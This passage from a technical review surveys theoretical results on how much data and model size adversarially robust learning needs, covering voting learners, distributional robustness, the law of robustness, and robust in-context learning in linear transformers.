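The proof for the realizable case counts leave-one-out mistakes. Among $m$ training examples, an example counts as a mistake if the vote built from the other $m-1$ misclassifies some allowed alteration of it. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that the number of mistakes, $q$, is at most $60d$, however large $m$ is. Since a removed example is statistically no different from a fresh one, the expected robust error after training on $m-1$ examples is at most $60d/m$.

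For each of the $q$ bad examples, fix one alteration $z_i$ that fools the vote. The argument then counts subsamples in two steps.

**Many classifiers make many errors.** Half of all subsamples omit example $i$. Their classifiers are the ones that voted when $i$ was removed, and at least half of them got $z_i$ wrong. So at least a quarter of all $2^m$ classifiers get $z_i$ wrong, and the average classifier is wrong on at least $q/4$ of the chosen alterations. Since no classifier can be wrong on more than $q$, at least one sixteenth of them must be wrong on $q/5$ or more.

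**Few subsamples can make the same errors.** If a classifier gets $z_i$ wrong, its subsample must have omitted example $i$, because RERM would otherwise have made it correct on every alteration of that example. Now record which of the $q$ alterations each classifier gets wrong. The VC dimension allows at most $(eq/d)^d$ such patterns when $q \ge d$. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least $2^m/\big(16(eq/d)^d\big)$ subsamples. But all of those subsamples omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and only $2^{m-q/5}$ subsamples can do that. Comparing the two counts gives

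$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only polynomially, so $q$ cannot exceed $60d$.

This argument holds for a perturbation set of any size, even an infinite one, because the proof uses only one damaging alteration per bad example.

In the agnostic setting, even the best classifier in $H$ makes some robust errors, so RERM may be wrong on examples it trained on. Hanneke and Shaeiri then keep the share of voters in favour of each label and use held-out examples to decide how large a share the positive label needs. If the best robust error in the class is $R^*$, the learner's robust error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

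$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

for a universal constant $C$. When $R^*$ is close to zero, the square-root term is small and the learner needs about as many examples as in the realizable setting. Montasser's agnostic bound is slightly weaker, with additional logarithmic factors.

These rates are optimal up to a constant factor, because they cover the case of an adversary who changes nothing, where robust learning is the same as ordinary learning. But a constant factor can still matter in practice. Robust learning could need ten times as many examples as ordinary learning at every $d$ and $\varepsilon$, and the theorems would still hold.

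### Why the Gaussian gap survives

The Gaussian gap is compatible with the new theorems because the theorems compare only the hardest distribution for each kind of learning. The table below gives the number of examples needed in three cases, leaving out constants and the dependence on $\delta$.

| Data | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clouds, 1% error | 1 | up to $\sqrt d$ |
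| Hard linearly separated data (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | $1/\varepsilon$ | $d/\varepsilon$ |
| Worst case over all distributions, realizable | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d/\varepsilon$ |

In the Gaussian model, both requirements are far below the worst case. With 10,000 coordinates and a 1% target, $d/\varepsilon$ is a million, but the earlier calculation gave one example for ordinary learning and five for robust learning. The extra data for robustness looks large there because ordinary learning needs so little. On Bhattacharjee and colleagues' separated data, ordinary learning also needs few examples, but robust learning needs as many as in the worst case, and the ratio between the two requirements grows in proportion to $d$.

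Requiring robustness can even make learning easier. Montasser and colleagues give an example in which the class contains every possible classifier and the adversary can turn any input into any other. The class has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable in the ordinary, non-robust setting. But only the two constant classifiers can be robust to this adversary, and if one of them is always right, one example is enough to identify it. This guarantee has little practical use because most real tasks have no classifier that is robust to such an adversary.

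This limits what the 2026 results imply about scale. They give an upper bound on the number of examples needed for robust generalization, but not on the ratio of that number to the number needed for ordinary generalization on a given task. That ratio could still rise with scale, as it does for Large A in the invented table. The bound also rises with model size, because a network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters. For a network with billions of parameters, the bound is far larger than any fine-tuning dataset, so we can't use it to tell whether a larger model needs fewer examples.

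### What the algorithm requires

The learner must know the perturbation set, because RERM checks every alteration in it. This requirement excludes disguised harmful requests, because nobody can list them all.

The realizable proof also needs RERM to be solvable, because it relies on each classifier being correct on every alteration of its training examples. Projected gradient descent can miss some of these alterations. Montasser shows that an efficient method for solving RERM would give an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting, but neither 2026 paper provides such a method for neural networks.

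Montasser's learner runs RERM on the order of $d^*$ times, and a matching theorem shows that this is sometimes unavoidable for learners that have access to the class only through RERM. For every $d$, there are classes with $d^* = 2^{d+1}-1$ on which any such learner that makes fewer than $d^*$ calls can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many training examples it has. For $d=10$, that means at least 2,047 calls, while three are enough for an optimal vote in ordinary learning. In these classes, after fewer than $d^*$ calls there is always a pair of points that need opposite labels but get the same label from each classifier returned so far, so the learner can only guess which is which. For linear classifiers, $d^*$ is proportional to $d$, so the number of calls is much smaller.

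Voting therefore replaces some labelled data with computation, the kind of exchange labelled (e) in the first section. Montasser cites an earlier result that, if every input has at most $K$ alterations, a single RERM run needs on the order of $d\log K/\varepsilon$ examples, ignoring other logarithmic factors. The 2019 construction shows that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid the $\log K$ factor. For the attack that appends ten tokens to a prompt, $K$ is about $10^{47}$ and its natural logarithm is about 108. Voting removes this factor of roughly a hundred from the bound on examples, but it may take many robust training runs instead of one.

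Neither paper tests its algorithm on a trained network, and no network trained in practice meets all the conditions of the theorems. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over adversarially trained networks would improve robust generalization. They suggest voting might reduce robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training lowers the robust loss on training examples but makes the network less robust on new inputs.

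Hanneke and Shaeiri also remark that voting over many models resembles adding parameters to one model. Earlier work found that an ensemble of random-feature models, simplified networks in which only the last layer learns, is equivalent to a single wider model. Other laws connect the number of parameters to how smoothly a network can fit its data. If a large network behaved like a vote over many smaller ones, scale might provide some of the benefit of bagging in a single training run. However, they state that no formal equivalence follows. The comparison is a reason to test large networks, but it gives no estimate of how much data they would save.

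### When the adversary changes the distribution

Distributionally robust learning also needs extra data. Its adversary changes how often different examples occur, whereas the adversary so far has altered each input separately. For example, a medical classifier might face a population in which a rare condition has become common. The adversary can reweight examples that already occur but cannot create new ones, and a divergence limits how far the new distribution $Q$ may be from the original $P$.

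The chi-squared divergence is the simplest case. If $L$ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the frequency of each example, the limit is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_P[(L-1)^2]\le c$ for some budget $c$. The best attack puts more weight on the examples that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier with ordinary error $p$, this raises the error to

$$p+\sqrt{2c\,p(1-p)},$$

until it reaches 100% at $p = 1/(1+2c)$. With $c=1/2$, an ordinary error of 1% becomes about 11%. To keep the error after reweighting at 1%, the ordinary error must be about 0.01%, which in the realizable setting takes roughly a hundred times as many examples.

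Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, worked out the requirement for a whole family of divergences, indexed by an order $k>1$, with chi-squared at $k=2$. In the realizable setting it is of order

$$\max\left\{\frac1\varepsilon,\ \frac{c^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{k/(k-1)}}\right\}\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

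The data requirement is still linear in $d$, but for a fixed budget it grows faster as the target error $\varepsilon$ falls. For chi-squared, it grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, so each tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ makes the requirement ten times larger relative to that of ordinary learning. The exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ approaches 1 for large $k$ and increases without limit as $k$ approaches 1. In the agnostic setting, where ordinary learning already needs order $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, the exponent exceeds 2 only for $k<2$.

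This kind of robustness needs no special training method. The error after reweighting depends only on the ordinary error, so a classifier that minimizes ordinary training error also minimizes robust training error. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that this approach comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible rates. A developer who expects only such reweighting should therefore collect more ordinary examples, since attacked examples would not help.

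Some shifts introduce situations that are absent from the training data. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) studies a learner that has data from several hospitals and must work at a new one. An adversary may choose the populations of all the hospitals, including the new one. No learner can guarantee a low error there, since the new hospital may have nothing in common with the others. The paper therefore compares the learner with every classifier in $H$ that has a low error at all the observed hospitals. On the new population, the learner must do nearly as well as the worst of these classifiers.

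With $s$ hospitals, this takes on the order of $s\,d$ examples in the worst case over classes of VC dimension $d$, for fixed error targets and ignoring logarithmic factors. Performing well only at the observed hospitals takes about $s+d$ examples. If the comparison also includes classifiers that fail at a small fraction $\gamma$ of the hospitals, the requirement falls to order $d/\gamma$, however many hospitals there are. With 1,000 hospitals and $\gamma$ set to 1%, the number of examples drops about tenfold, but the guarantee is weaker because the learner may now do as badly as the worst classifier in a larger set.

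Dwork and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, labelled examples from the new hospital do not reduce the number needed from the other hospitals until there are enough of them, on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, to learn from the new hospital alone. The proof does not assume that the populations resemble one another, so a small sample may well help where they do.

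## Does theory say that larger networks generalize more robustly?

The worst-case bounds in the previous section generally require more examples for larger networks. But another group of results, the law of robustness, gives a reason to use a larger network, because one with too few parameters can fit noisy training data only by changing its output abruptly between nearby inputs. The networks in this section are not pretrained, and "larger" means having more parameters.

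### Smooth fits and steep fits

Suppose a network computes a score $f(x)$ between $-1$ and $1$ and predicts the class from its sign. Its Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which the score changes as the input moves:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

If the network fits a training example exactly, its score there is $+1$ or $-1$, and an adversary must move the input by a Euclidean distance of at least $1/\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ to change the prediction. For inputs of length about 1, a Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantees that no change smaller than a tenth of that length alters the prediction.

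A network interpolates its training data if $f(x_i) = y_i$ for every example. The law also covers networks that fit the data less closely, as long as they fit some of the noise in the labels. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label given the input. If the correct labels are $+1$ or $-1$ and random errors flip 6.7% of them, then $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, and no predictor can have a mean squared error below 0.25 on fresh data. A network with an error of 0.09 on a large training set must therefore have memorized some of the flipped labels.

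### Why a smooth fit needs about $nd$ parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks with $p$ parameters and $n$ noisy examples with $d$ coordinates each. If the training error is below the noise level by a margin $\eta$, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Keeping the Lipschitz constant fixed therefore takes a number of parameters of order $nd$. Fitting the labels without regard to smoothness takes only about $n$.

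The proof first asks how likely a single function, chosen before anyone sees the data, is to fit random labels. It assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a random input is almost constant. For a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and some constant $c$,

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big] \le 2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

High-dimensional Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere have this property. The labels $+1$ and $-1$ are 2 apart, so the function's mean is at least 1 away from one of them. The function reaches that label with probability at most $2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$, and about half of the examples have that label. Ignoring constants in the exponent, the probability of fitting all $n$ examples is therefore at most $e^{-nd/L^2}$.

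The second step counts the functions that the network can represent. With $p$ parameters of limited size, each rounded to a fine grid, there are about $e^p$ of them, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits the data is then at most

$$e^{\,p - nd/L^2},$$

which is tiny unless $p$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law.

The law needs a limit on parameter size because a single parameter of unlimited size could encode many different functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network that does this with one adjustable parameter and does not obey the law. Two-layer networks of ReLU neurons, whose output is zero for negative inputs and equal to the input otherwise, obey the law even without the limit. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that $m$ such neurons need a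 Lipschitz constant of order at least $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor, however large the weights. This is the same law, since the network has about $md$ parameters. Shmalo also constructed a smooth fit with $2n$ neurons for well-separated high-dimensional inputs.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes other assumptions, for example by allowing each input to depend on the one before it. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers, which also need on the order of $nd$ parameters to combine low training error with stable predictions.

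### The numbers for image datasets

The value of $d$ is uncertain for real images. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for a smaller "effective dimension". They guess that this dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values in each image for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs. The table applies a hundredfold reduction to all three datasets.

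| Dataset | Images, $n$ | Values per image, $d$ | $nd$ | $nd/100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | $4.7\times10^7$ | $4.7\times10^5$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | $1.5\times10^8$ | $1.5\times10^6$ |
| ImageNet | 14 million | about 200,000 | $2.8\times10^{12}$ | $2.8\times10^{10}$ |

On this basis, Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, when researchers were training robust networks with $10^8$ to $10^9$. They called the comparison highly speculative. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would put $nd$ at $5.6\times10^8$, within the range of networks at the time. The prediction therefore varies about fiftyfold between two plausible values of $d$. The theorem also concerns Euclidean distance, whereas most image experiments limit the change to each pixel.

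Whatever the right $d$ is, the number of parameters required grows with the amount of data, so under this law extra parameters don't replace extra data. A developer who collects ten times as many examples, and still trains the network to fit their noise, needs ten times as many parameters to keep the same bound on smoothness. If the network stays the same size, the bound on its Lipschitz constant rises by a factor of about three.

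Training a large network and then distilling it into a small one (training the small network to imitate the large one) does not avoid the requirement. Bubeck and Sellke show that this improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size. Stopping training when the error reaches the noise level can avoid the requirement, because the law applies only to networks that fit the training data with error below that level.

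### Why enough parameters do not guarantee robustness

The law states what a smooth fit to the training data requires. A network can have $nd$ parameters and still be steep, and it can be smooth on the training data and useless elsewhere. An example that Bubeck and Sellke use for another purpose shows this clearly:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n g(\|x-x_i\|)\,y_i,$$

where $g$ falls smoothly from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance 1. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, all the training inputs are more than 1 apart, so $f$ fits every label. It has $n(d+1)$ parameters and a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with $n$ or $d$. But a new random point is also more than 1 away from every training input, so its score is zero and $f$ makes no prediction. This function meets the law's requirement with about as few parameters as possible, yet it has learned nothing about new inputs.

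Bubeck and Sellke also derive a bound that does concern new data. For networks with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the difference between the average loss on training data and on new data is at most of order

$$L\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

ignoring logarithms and some smaller terms. To keep this difference below a fixed value, $n$ must be of order $L^2p/d$. For a network with $10^8$ parameters, $L=1$ and 3,072 input values, $p/d$ is about 33,000, whereas a standard bound based on parameter count alone would have $10^8$ in its place. But the saving comes from smoothness and from the assumption about the inputs. At a fixed $L$, adding parameters makes the bound worse.

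### What remains without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution of inputs with length at most 1. Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order $\eta\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. The bound therefore requires only about $n$ parameters for a smooth fit, but it does not prove that $n$ are enough. Wu and colleagues note that the bound agrees with reports of networks fitting CIFAR-10 robustly with about $10^6$ parameters and ImageNet with $10^7$ to $10^8$. The ImageNet figure is far below Bubeck and Sellke's guess.

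Their second bound, of order $\eta\,n^{1/d}$, holds for any number of parameters. As $n$ grows, the training inputs get closer together, and the score has to change quickly between close neighbours whose noisy labels conflict. Wu and colleagues conclude that very large datasets can harm robustness. But at realistic dimensions the effect is tiny. The factor $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, and for ImageNet it is only 1.5 even with an effective dimension of 40. Doubling $n^{1/d}$ takes $2^d$ times as much data, and the constants in the theorem reduce the bound by a further factor of more than 700.

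### From the law to robust test error

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, set out to connect the law to robust error on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. They measure robust loss as the largest squared error that an adversary can cause by moving the input a Euclidean distance of at most $\rho$. Such a move changes the score by at most $L\rho$. If the ordinary training error is $a^2$, the robust training loss is therefore at most $(a+L\rho)^2$. On new data the robust loss is at least $\sigma^2$, because of the noise. Hence

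$$\text{robust test loss} - \text{robust training loss} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - (a+L\rho)^2.$$

In the example with flipped labels, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $a = 0.3$. With $L=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the robust training loss is at most 0.16. Every predictor has a test loss of at least 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.09. A smooth network that has fitted noise will therefore look more robust on its training examples than it is on new ones. A smaller $L$ widens the guaranteed gap only by lowering the upper bound on the training loss, so the wider gap does not mean that smoothness is harmful.

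More and colleagues then convert the gap into lower bounds on $L$. For all Lipschitz functions together, the bound has order $n^{1/d}$, as in Wu and colleagues' work. For only those functions whose robust losses on new data have a mean square of at most $r$, the bound also depends on $\rho$ and $\sqrt{r/n}$. With abundant data, this second bound approaches $(\sigma-a)/\rho$, which is 2 in the example.

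The number of parameters does not appear in any of these bounds. More and colleagues say it would appear only with a further assumption, such as isoperimetry. Their theorems therefore link fitting noise to a robust generalization gap but do not show that a larger network has lower robust test error.

### Tasks that need enormous networks

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, study robust test error directly and find that keeping it low can require far more parameters than the law does. If the two classes are well separated, a ReLU network with $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can correctly classify every allowed alteration of $n$ training examples. But low robust error on new inputs can require exponentially many parameters in $d$, even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

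An example shows why. A flat sheet, $x_d = \tfrac12$, has a grid of positions marked on it, with $K$ along each of the other $d-1$ axes. Each position has one input, placed very slightly above or below the sheet and labelled accordingly. The sheet classifies every input correctly. But an adversary can push any input through the sheet, so a robust boundary must pass well below the inputs labelled "above" and well above the others. It must therefore bend down or up at each position, in one of $2^{K^{d-1}}$ possible patterns.

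A network that can produce every such pattern must have an enormous VC dimension, and therefore very many parameters. Li and colleagues prove that for some patterns, every network with fewer than about $K^{(d-1)/6}$ parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant. With $K=5$ and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is about $10^{91}$ parameters. More training data cannot bring a smaller network's error below that constant, because the network cannot represent a more robust classifier. The result holds for any family of models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

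Real images probably do not hide such patterns in all their pixels. Li and colleagues therefore also consider inputs on a curved surface with only $k$ intrinsic dimensions. A size exponential in $k$, apart from a factor of $\log d$ in the exponent, is then enough under some conditions on the surface. For some classes it must still be at least of order

$$\left(s\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2},$$

where $s$ is the distance between the classes, measured by the largest change to any pixel. Take images with 3,072 values and classes 0.06 apart. With $k=40$ the expression is about 400,000, which is a small network today. With $k=100$ it is about $10^{24}$. The theorem could thus be harmless or prohibitive for the same dataset, depending on an intrinsic dimension that researchers can only estimate roughly. The adversary may not be responsible for all of this cost, either. When the classes are separated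 but otherwise arbitrary, Li and colleagues show that even zero standard error can take exponentially many parameters.

### When extra parameters make robustness worse

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analyse a model in which adding parameters can increase robust error. The task is regression with a linear target,

$$y = \langle x,\beta\rangle + \xi,$$

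where $x$ is standard Gaussian, $\beta$ has length 1 and $\xi$ is noise. The model is a random-features network,

$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\theta_\ell\,\phi(\langle w_\ell,x\rangle),$$

with a fixed activation function $\phi$. The directions $w_\ell$ are random and stay fixed, so adversarial training adjusts only the $N$ output weights $\theta_\ell$. Hassani and Javanmard derive an exact formula for the robust error when $N$, $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion to one another. Simulations with $d=100$ and $n=300$ matched it closely.

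Without an adversary, the error peaks near $N=n$ and then falls, and the largest networks do best. When an adversary can move the input by a small Euclidean distance, and there are three examples per dimension and no label noise, the robust error is lowest at some finite $N$ above $n$, and larger networks do worse. With a hundred examples per dimension and an adversary limited to distance 0.1, the robust error in one setting rises over the whole range of sizes. Against an adversary who can move the input by 1 or more, the trained network is worse at every size than a predictor that always answers zero.

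This result is consistent with the law of robustness, under which many parameters are necessary for a smooth fit below the noise level but not sufficient. Hassani and Javanmard point out that fitting the training labels closely may not be desirable for robustness. An underparametrized model can fit them imperfectly and still have a small Lipschitz constant.

The choice of model explains more of the disagreement than label noise does, since the harm appears even with perfect labels. The target depends on one direction, $\beta$. A network that could learn its features might turn its neurons towards $\beta$, while a random-features network can only reweight the directions it started with. Still, fixed features do not always prevent robustness. According to Peter, Bombari and colleagues found in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023) that random-features models remain non-robust at every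 size, by their measure of sensitivity, but that some neural-tangent-kernel models reach the smoothness that the law allows once $p$ is of order $nd$. Neural-tangent-kernel models approximate networks whose weights barely move during training, and they do not learn new features either. Robustness therefore depends on the kind of features a model has, which its parameter count does not capture.

### Can parameters take the place of examples?

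The grid of Li and colleagues also gives a minimum for how much data a sufficiently large network would need. With $d=10$ and $K=5$, the grid has $5^9$, or about 2 million, equally likely positions. For each position, a single random choice determines whether the input lies above or below the sheet. If a position is missing from the training data, the adversary can move its input onto the sheet, where the label can't be inferred, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. Reaching 10% robust error therefore takes at least 3.1 million examples, whatever the size of the network. An efficient method that learns a flat boundary needs on the order of a thousand examples to reach 10% standard error. A larger network can represent the right boundary, but its size doesn't help determine which way the boundary bends at positions missing from the training data.

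Requiring the learned function to be smooth does not make up for too little data either. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every learning method that returns a function with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, regardless of the number of parameters. In 10 dimensions with $L=1$, for any such method trained on fewer than about 524,000 examples, there is a distribution on which its expected squared error is at least 0.25 above the noise level.

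Size and data also appear as separate requirements in ordinary learning. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, study two-layer networks of width $W$ on tasks that a network of width $W_0$ can solve with some margin. For a fixed margin and number of input dimensions, the standard error after minimizing the training loss is at most of order

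$$\frac{W_0}{W} + \frac{W_0}{\sqrt n},$$

leaving out a term for the confidence level. Widening the network shrinks only the first term. They also prove that some tasks need at least on the order of $dW_0$ examples however wide the trained network is. With fewer examples, some network that minimizes the training loss generalizes poorly.

Of the five meanings in the first section, these theorems support only (d), a lower floor, because a larger network may be able to represent a robust classifier that a small one cannot. None of them shows that a larger network needs fewer examples to meet a target that both can reach, or that the ratio of robust to standard examples falls. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the lower bound on the number of examples is the same for every network size. Larger networks might still learn robust classifiers from fewer examples in practice, perhaps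 by acting like the votes over many classifiers that Hanneke and Shaeiri analyse, but none of these theorems proves it. They therefore give developers no reason to collect fewer attacked examples when enlarging an untrained network.

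## Can prior knowledge from pretraining replace task data?

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for networks of every size, but only if the learner starts with no information about the class centre $\theta$. A pretrained model may already encode something about which class each weakly predictive feature indicates, so it would have less to learn from the task data.

### What prior knowledge is worth in examples

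The calculation below extends the earlier numerical example with two Gaussian clouds and, like it, does not come from any of the papers. Suppose pretraining explains a share $p$ of the variance of $\theta$, spread evenly over the coordinates. The learner's uncertainty about each coordinate then starts at a variance of $1-p$ instead of 1. Each task example measures every coordinate with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Precision is one divided by variance, and the precisions of independent Gaussian measurements add up. If the learner can explain a share $q$ after $n$ examples, then

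$$\frac{1}{1-q} = \frac{1}{1-p} + \frac{n}{\sigma^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{1-q}-\frac{1}{1-p}\right).$$

With $p=0$, this is the earlier formula, $q = n/(n+\sigma^2)$. At $d=10^8$, the noise variance is 4,000. An error of 1% requires $q$ to be 4.6% with an adversary and 0.022% without one. The table gives the number of task examples needed by a learner that uses its best estimate of $\theta$ as its weights.

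| Share of $\theta$ explained by pretraining | Examples for 1% standard error | Examples for 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 190 |
| 1% | 0 | about 150 |
| 2% | 0 | about 110 |
| 4% | 0 | about 26 |
| 4.6% | 0 | 0 |

Pretraining that explains a fraction $p$ of $\theta$ replaces $\sigma^2p/(1-p)$ task examples, or about 82 when $p$ is 2%. This is the head start labelled (c) in the first section, because each further example adds as much precision as it would have without pretraining. Pretraining does not improve the ratio of examples needed for robust generalization to those needed for standard generalization. It removes the need for task examples in standard generalization first, and doing the same for robust generalization takes about 200 times as much prior knowledge.

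Prior knowledge can replace task data only if it concerns the direction that separates the classes. If pretraining taught the model the exact centre of a related task, $p$ is the square of the correlation between the coordinates of the two centres, so even a correlation of 0.2 gives a $p$ of 4%. If the two centres are uncorrelated, $p$ is zero however much data the model saw in pretraining.

The amount of prior knowledge needed also depends on how it is spread across the coordinates. If pretraining gives a model the exact values of 34,000 of the hundred million coordinates, which account for only 0.034% of the variance of $\theta$, the model can ignore the rest and reach 1% robust error without any task examples. If the model instead has imprecise knowledge of every coordinate, that knowledge has to explain 4.6% of the variance to reach the same error, because the adversary can exploit the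 errors in all hundred million weights.

### Pretraining on randomly rotated tasks

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies tasks for which pretraining reveals nothing about the direction. Each task again consists of two Gaussian clouds, with inputs

$$x = y\,U a,\qquad a\sim N(\mu,\Sigma).$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ are the same in all tasks, but each task has its own random rotation $U$. The class centre $U\mu$ therefore points in a random direction in each new task, so its direction can't be predicted from earlier tasks. The tasks share only the centre's length and the way the noise is arranged around it.

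The model is a linear transformer, which simplifies the architecture behind language models by omitting the softmax step in attention. Its prompt contains $N$ labelled examples and one query to classify. The adversary may move the query by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which must be less than the length of $\mu$, but cannot alter the examples. The model's parameters stay fixed after pretraining, so it can adapt to a new task only by in-context learning, which means using the examples in its prompt.

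The best robust classifier for a task has the weights

$$w = U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an adversary and grows with the adversary's strength. Take a task with two clues. One is strong but noisy, with mean 1 and variance 1, and the other is faint but reliable, with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an adversary, the best weights are 1 and 10, which give a standard error of 8%. An adversary who can move the input by 0.51 raises the error of this classifier to 99%. The best weights against that adversary, with $\tau=1$, are about 0.5 and 0.1. They lower the robust error to 31% but raise the standard error to 15%.

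A linear transformer can compute such weights layer by layer. Multiplying each example by its label and averaging gives an estimate of $U\mu$, which one layer can use as its weights. Each further layer can apply the covariance again, so $L$ layers can combine $\mu, \Sigma\mu, \dots, \Sigma^{L-1}\mu$. Let $r$ be the number of distinct noise variances among the directions in which $\mu$ has a component. The best weights are a combination of the first $r$ of these terms, and Kumano proves that $r$ layers are enough to approach the lowest possible robust error on every task in the family as $N$ grows. Making the network larger by adding layers can therefore let it represent a better procedure for learning from the prompt.

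Pretraining can also find that procedure. Suppose the model has at least $r$ layers and minimizes its loss on attacked queries from $T$ pretraining tasks. Kumano shows that its robust error on a new task then exceeds the lowest possible by at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N,$$

with constants that may depend on the dimension, the depth and the adversary. More pretraining tasks shrink only the first term. However large $T$ is, the second term still depends on examples from the new task.

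Ordinary pretraining, without attacked queries, leads to the weights with $\tau = 0$. These weights have excess robust error that remains even with unlimited tasks and examples in the prompt. In the two-clue task, this excess would be 68 percentage points. The exception is $r=1$, when the noise has the same variance in every direction that matters. Changing $\tau$ then rescales the weights without changing their direction, so ordinary pretraining also produces the best robust classifier.

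### Why robust prediction still needs more examples

Adversarial pretraining does not close the gap between the number of examples needed for low standard error and the number needed for low robust error. Kumano proves this for a centre whose length is of order $\sqrt d$, noise of roughly constant size in every direction, and an adversary who can cancel all but a constant amount of the centre's length. For large $d$, the model needs one example in its prompt to come within a fixed margin of the lowest possible standard error, but on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples to come within the same margin of the lowest possible robust error. The theorem covers every depth and parameter setting, so no amount of pretraining can close the gap.

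Suppose $d=10{,}000$, the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the centre has length 100, and the adversary can move the query by 97. A classifier that uses the exact centre keeps a margin of 3 standard deviations and has a robust error of about 0.1%. If the classifier instead uses the average of $N$ examples, the cosine of the angle between that average and the centre is about $1/\sqrt{1+1/N}$. After one example the cosine is 0.71, which leaves 71 of the 100 units of signal. That is ample for ordinary accuracy but not for robust accuracy, because the adversary can remove 97. After 50 examples the cosine is 0.99, so a margin of about 2 remains and the robust error is about 2%. With a million coordinates, a centre of length 1,000 and an adversary limited to 997, reaching the same robust error requires about 500 examples.

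Kumano proves the lower bound by counting the directions a learner must tell apart. In $d$ dimensions, exponentially many directions differ from one another by an angle of order $d^{-1/4}$, which is just large enough that choosing the wrong one loses a constant amount of signal. Identifying the right direction takes information of order $d$, and each example provides at most order $\sqrt d$, so the learner needs about $\sqrt d$ examples. Pretraining on randomly rotated tasks cannot narrow down the candidates, because every direction remains equally likely.

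Even a prior that did concern the direction would replace few examples here, because a vague prior replaces many only when each example is very noisy. The formula for the value of a prior, $\sigma^2p/(1-p)$, now has $\sigma^2=1$ instead of 4,000. Knowing half the variance of the centre in advance would replace one of the 50 examples, and knowing 90% would replace nine.

The gap also depends on the adversary being almost as strong as the signal. If the adversary could move the query by only 50, a single example would leave a margin of about 21 standard deviations, and both errors would be practically zero.

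### Does robustness transfer to new tasks in practice?

Kumano tested the theory on artificial tasks with 100 dimensions and $r=10$. With 40,000 pretraining tasks and 100,000 examples per prompt, adversarially pretrained models became more robust with depth, and the ten-layer model essentially reached the lowest possible robust error. A two-layer model also came close, so the theorem's depth requirement is sufficient but not always necessary.

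A second experiment varied the number of examples per prompt, using ten-layer models and 1,000 pretraining tasks. After ordinary pretraining, going from 10 to 500 examples raised standard accuracy from 84.6% to 98.7% but lowered accuracy under attack from 63.5% to 39.6%. Accuracy under attack varied widely between runs, but its decline fits the theory, because more unaltered examples bring the model closer to a classifier that is accurate and fragile. After adversarial pretraining, accuracy under attack rose from 67.8% with 10 examples to 75.5% with 50 and 77.5% with 500.

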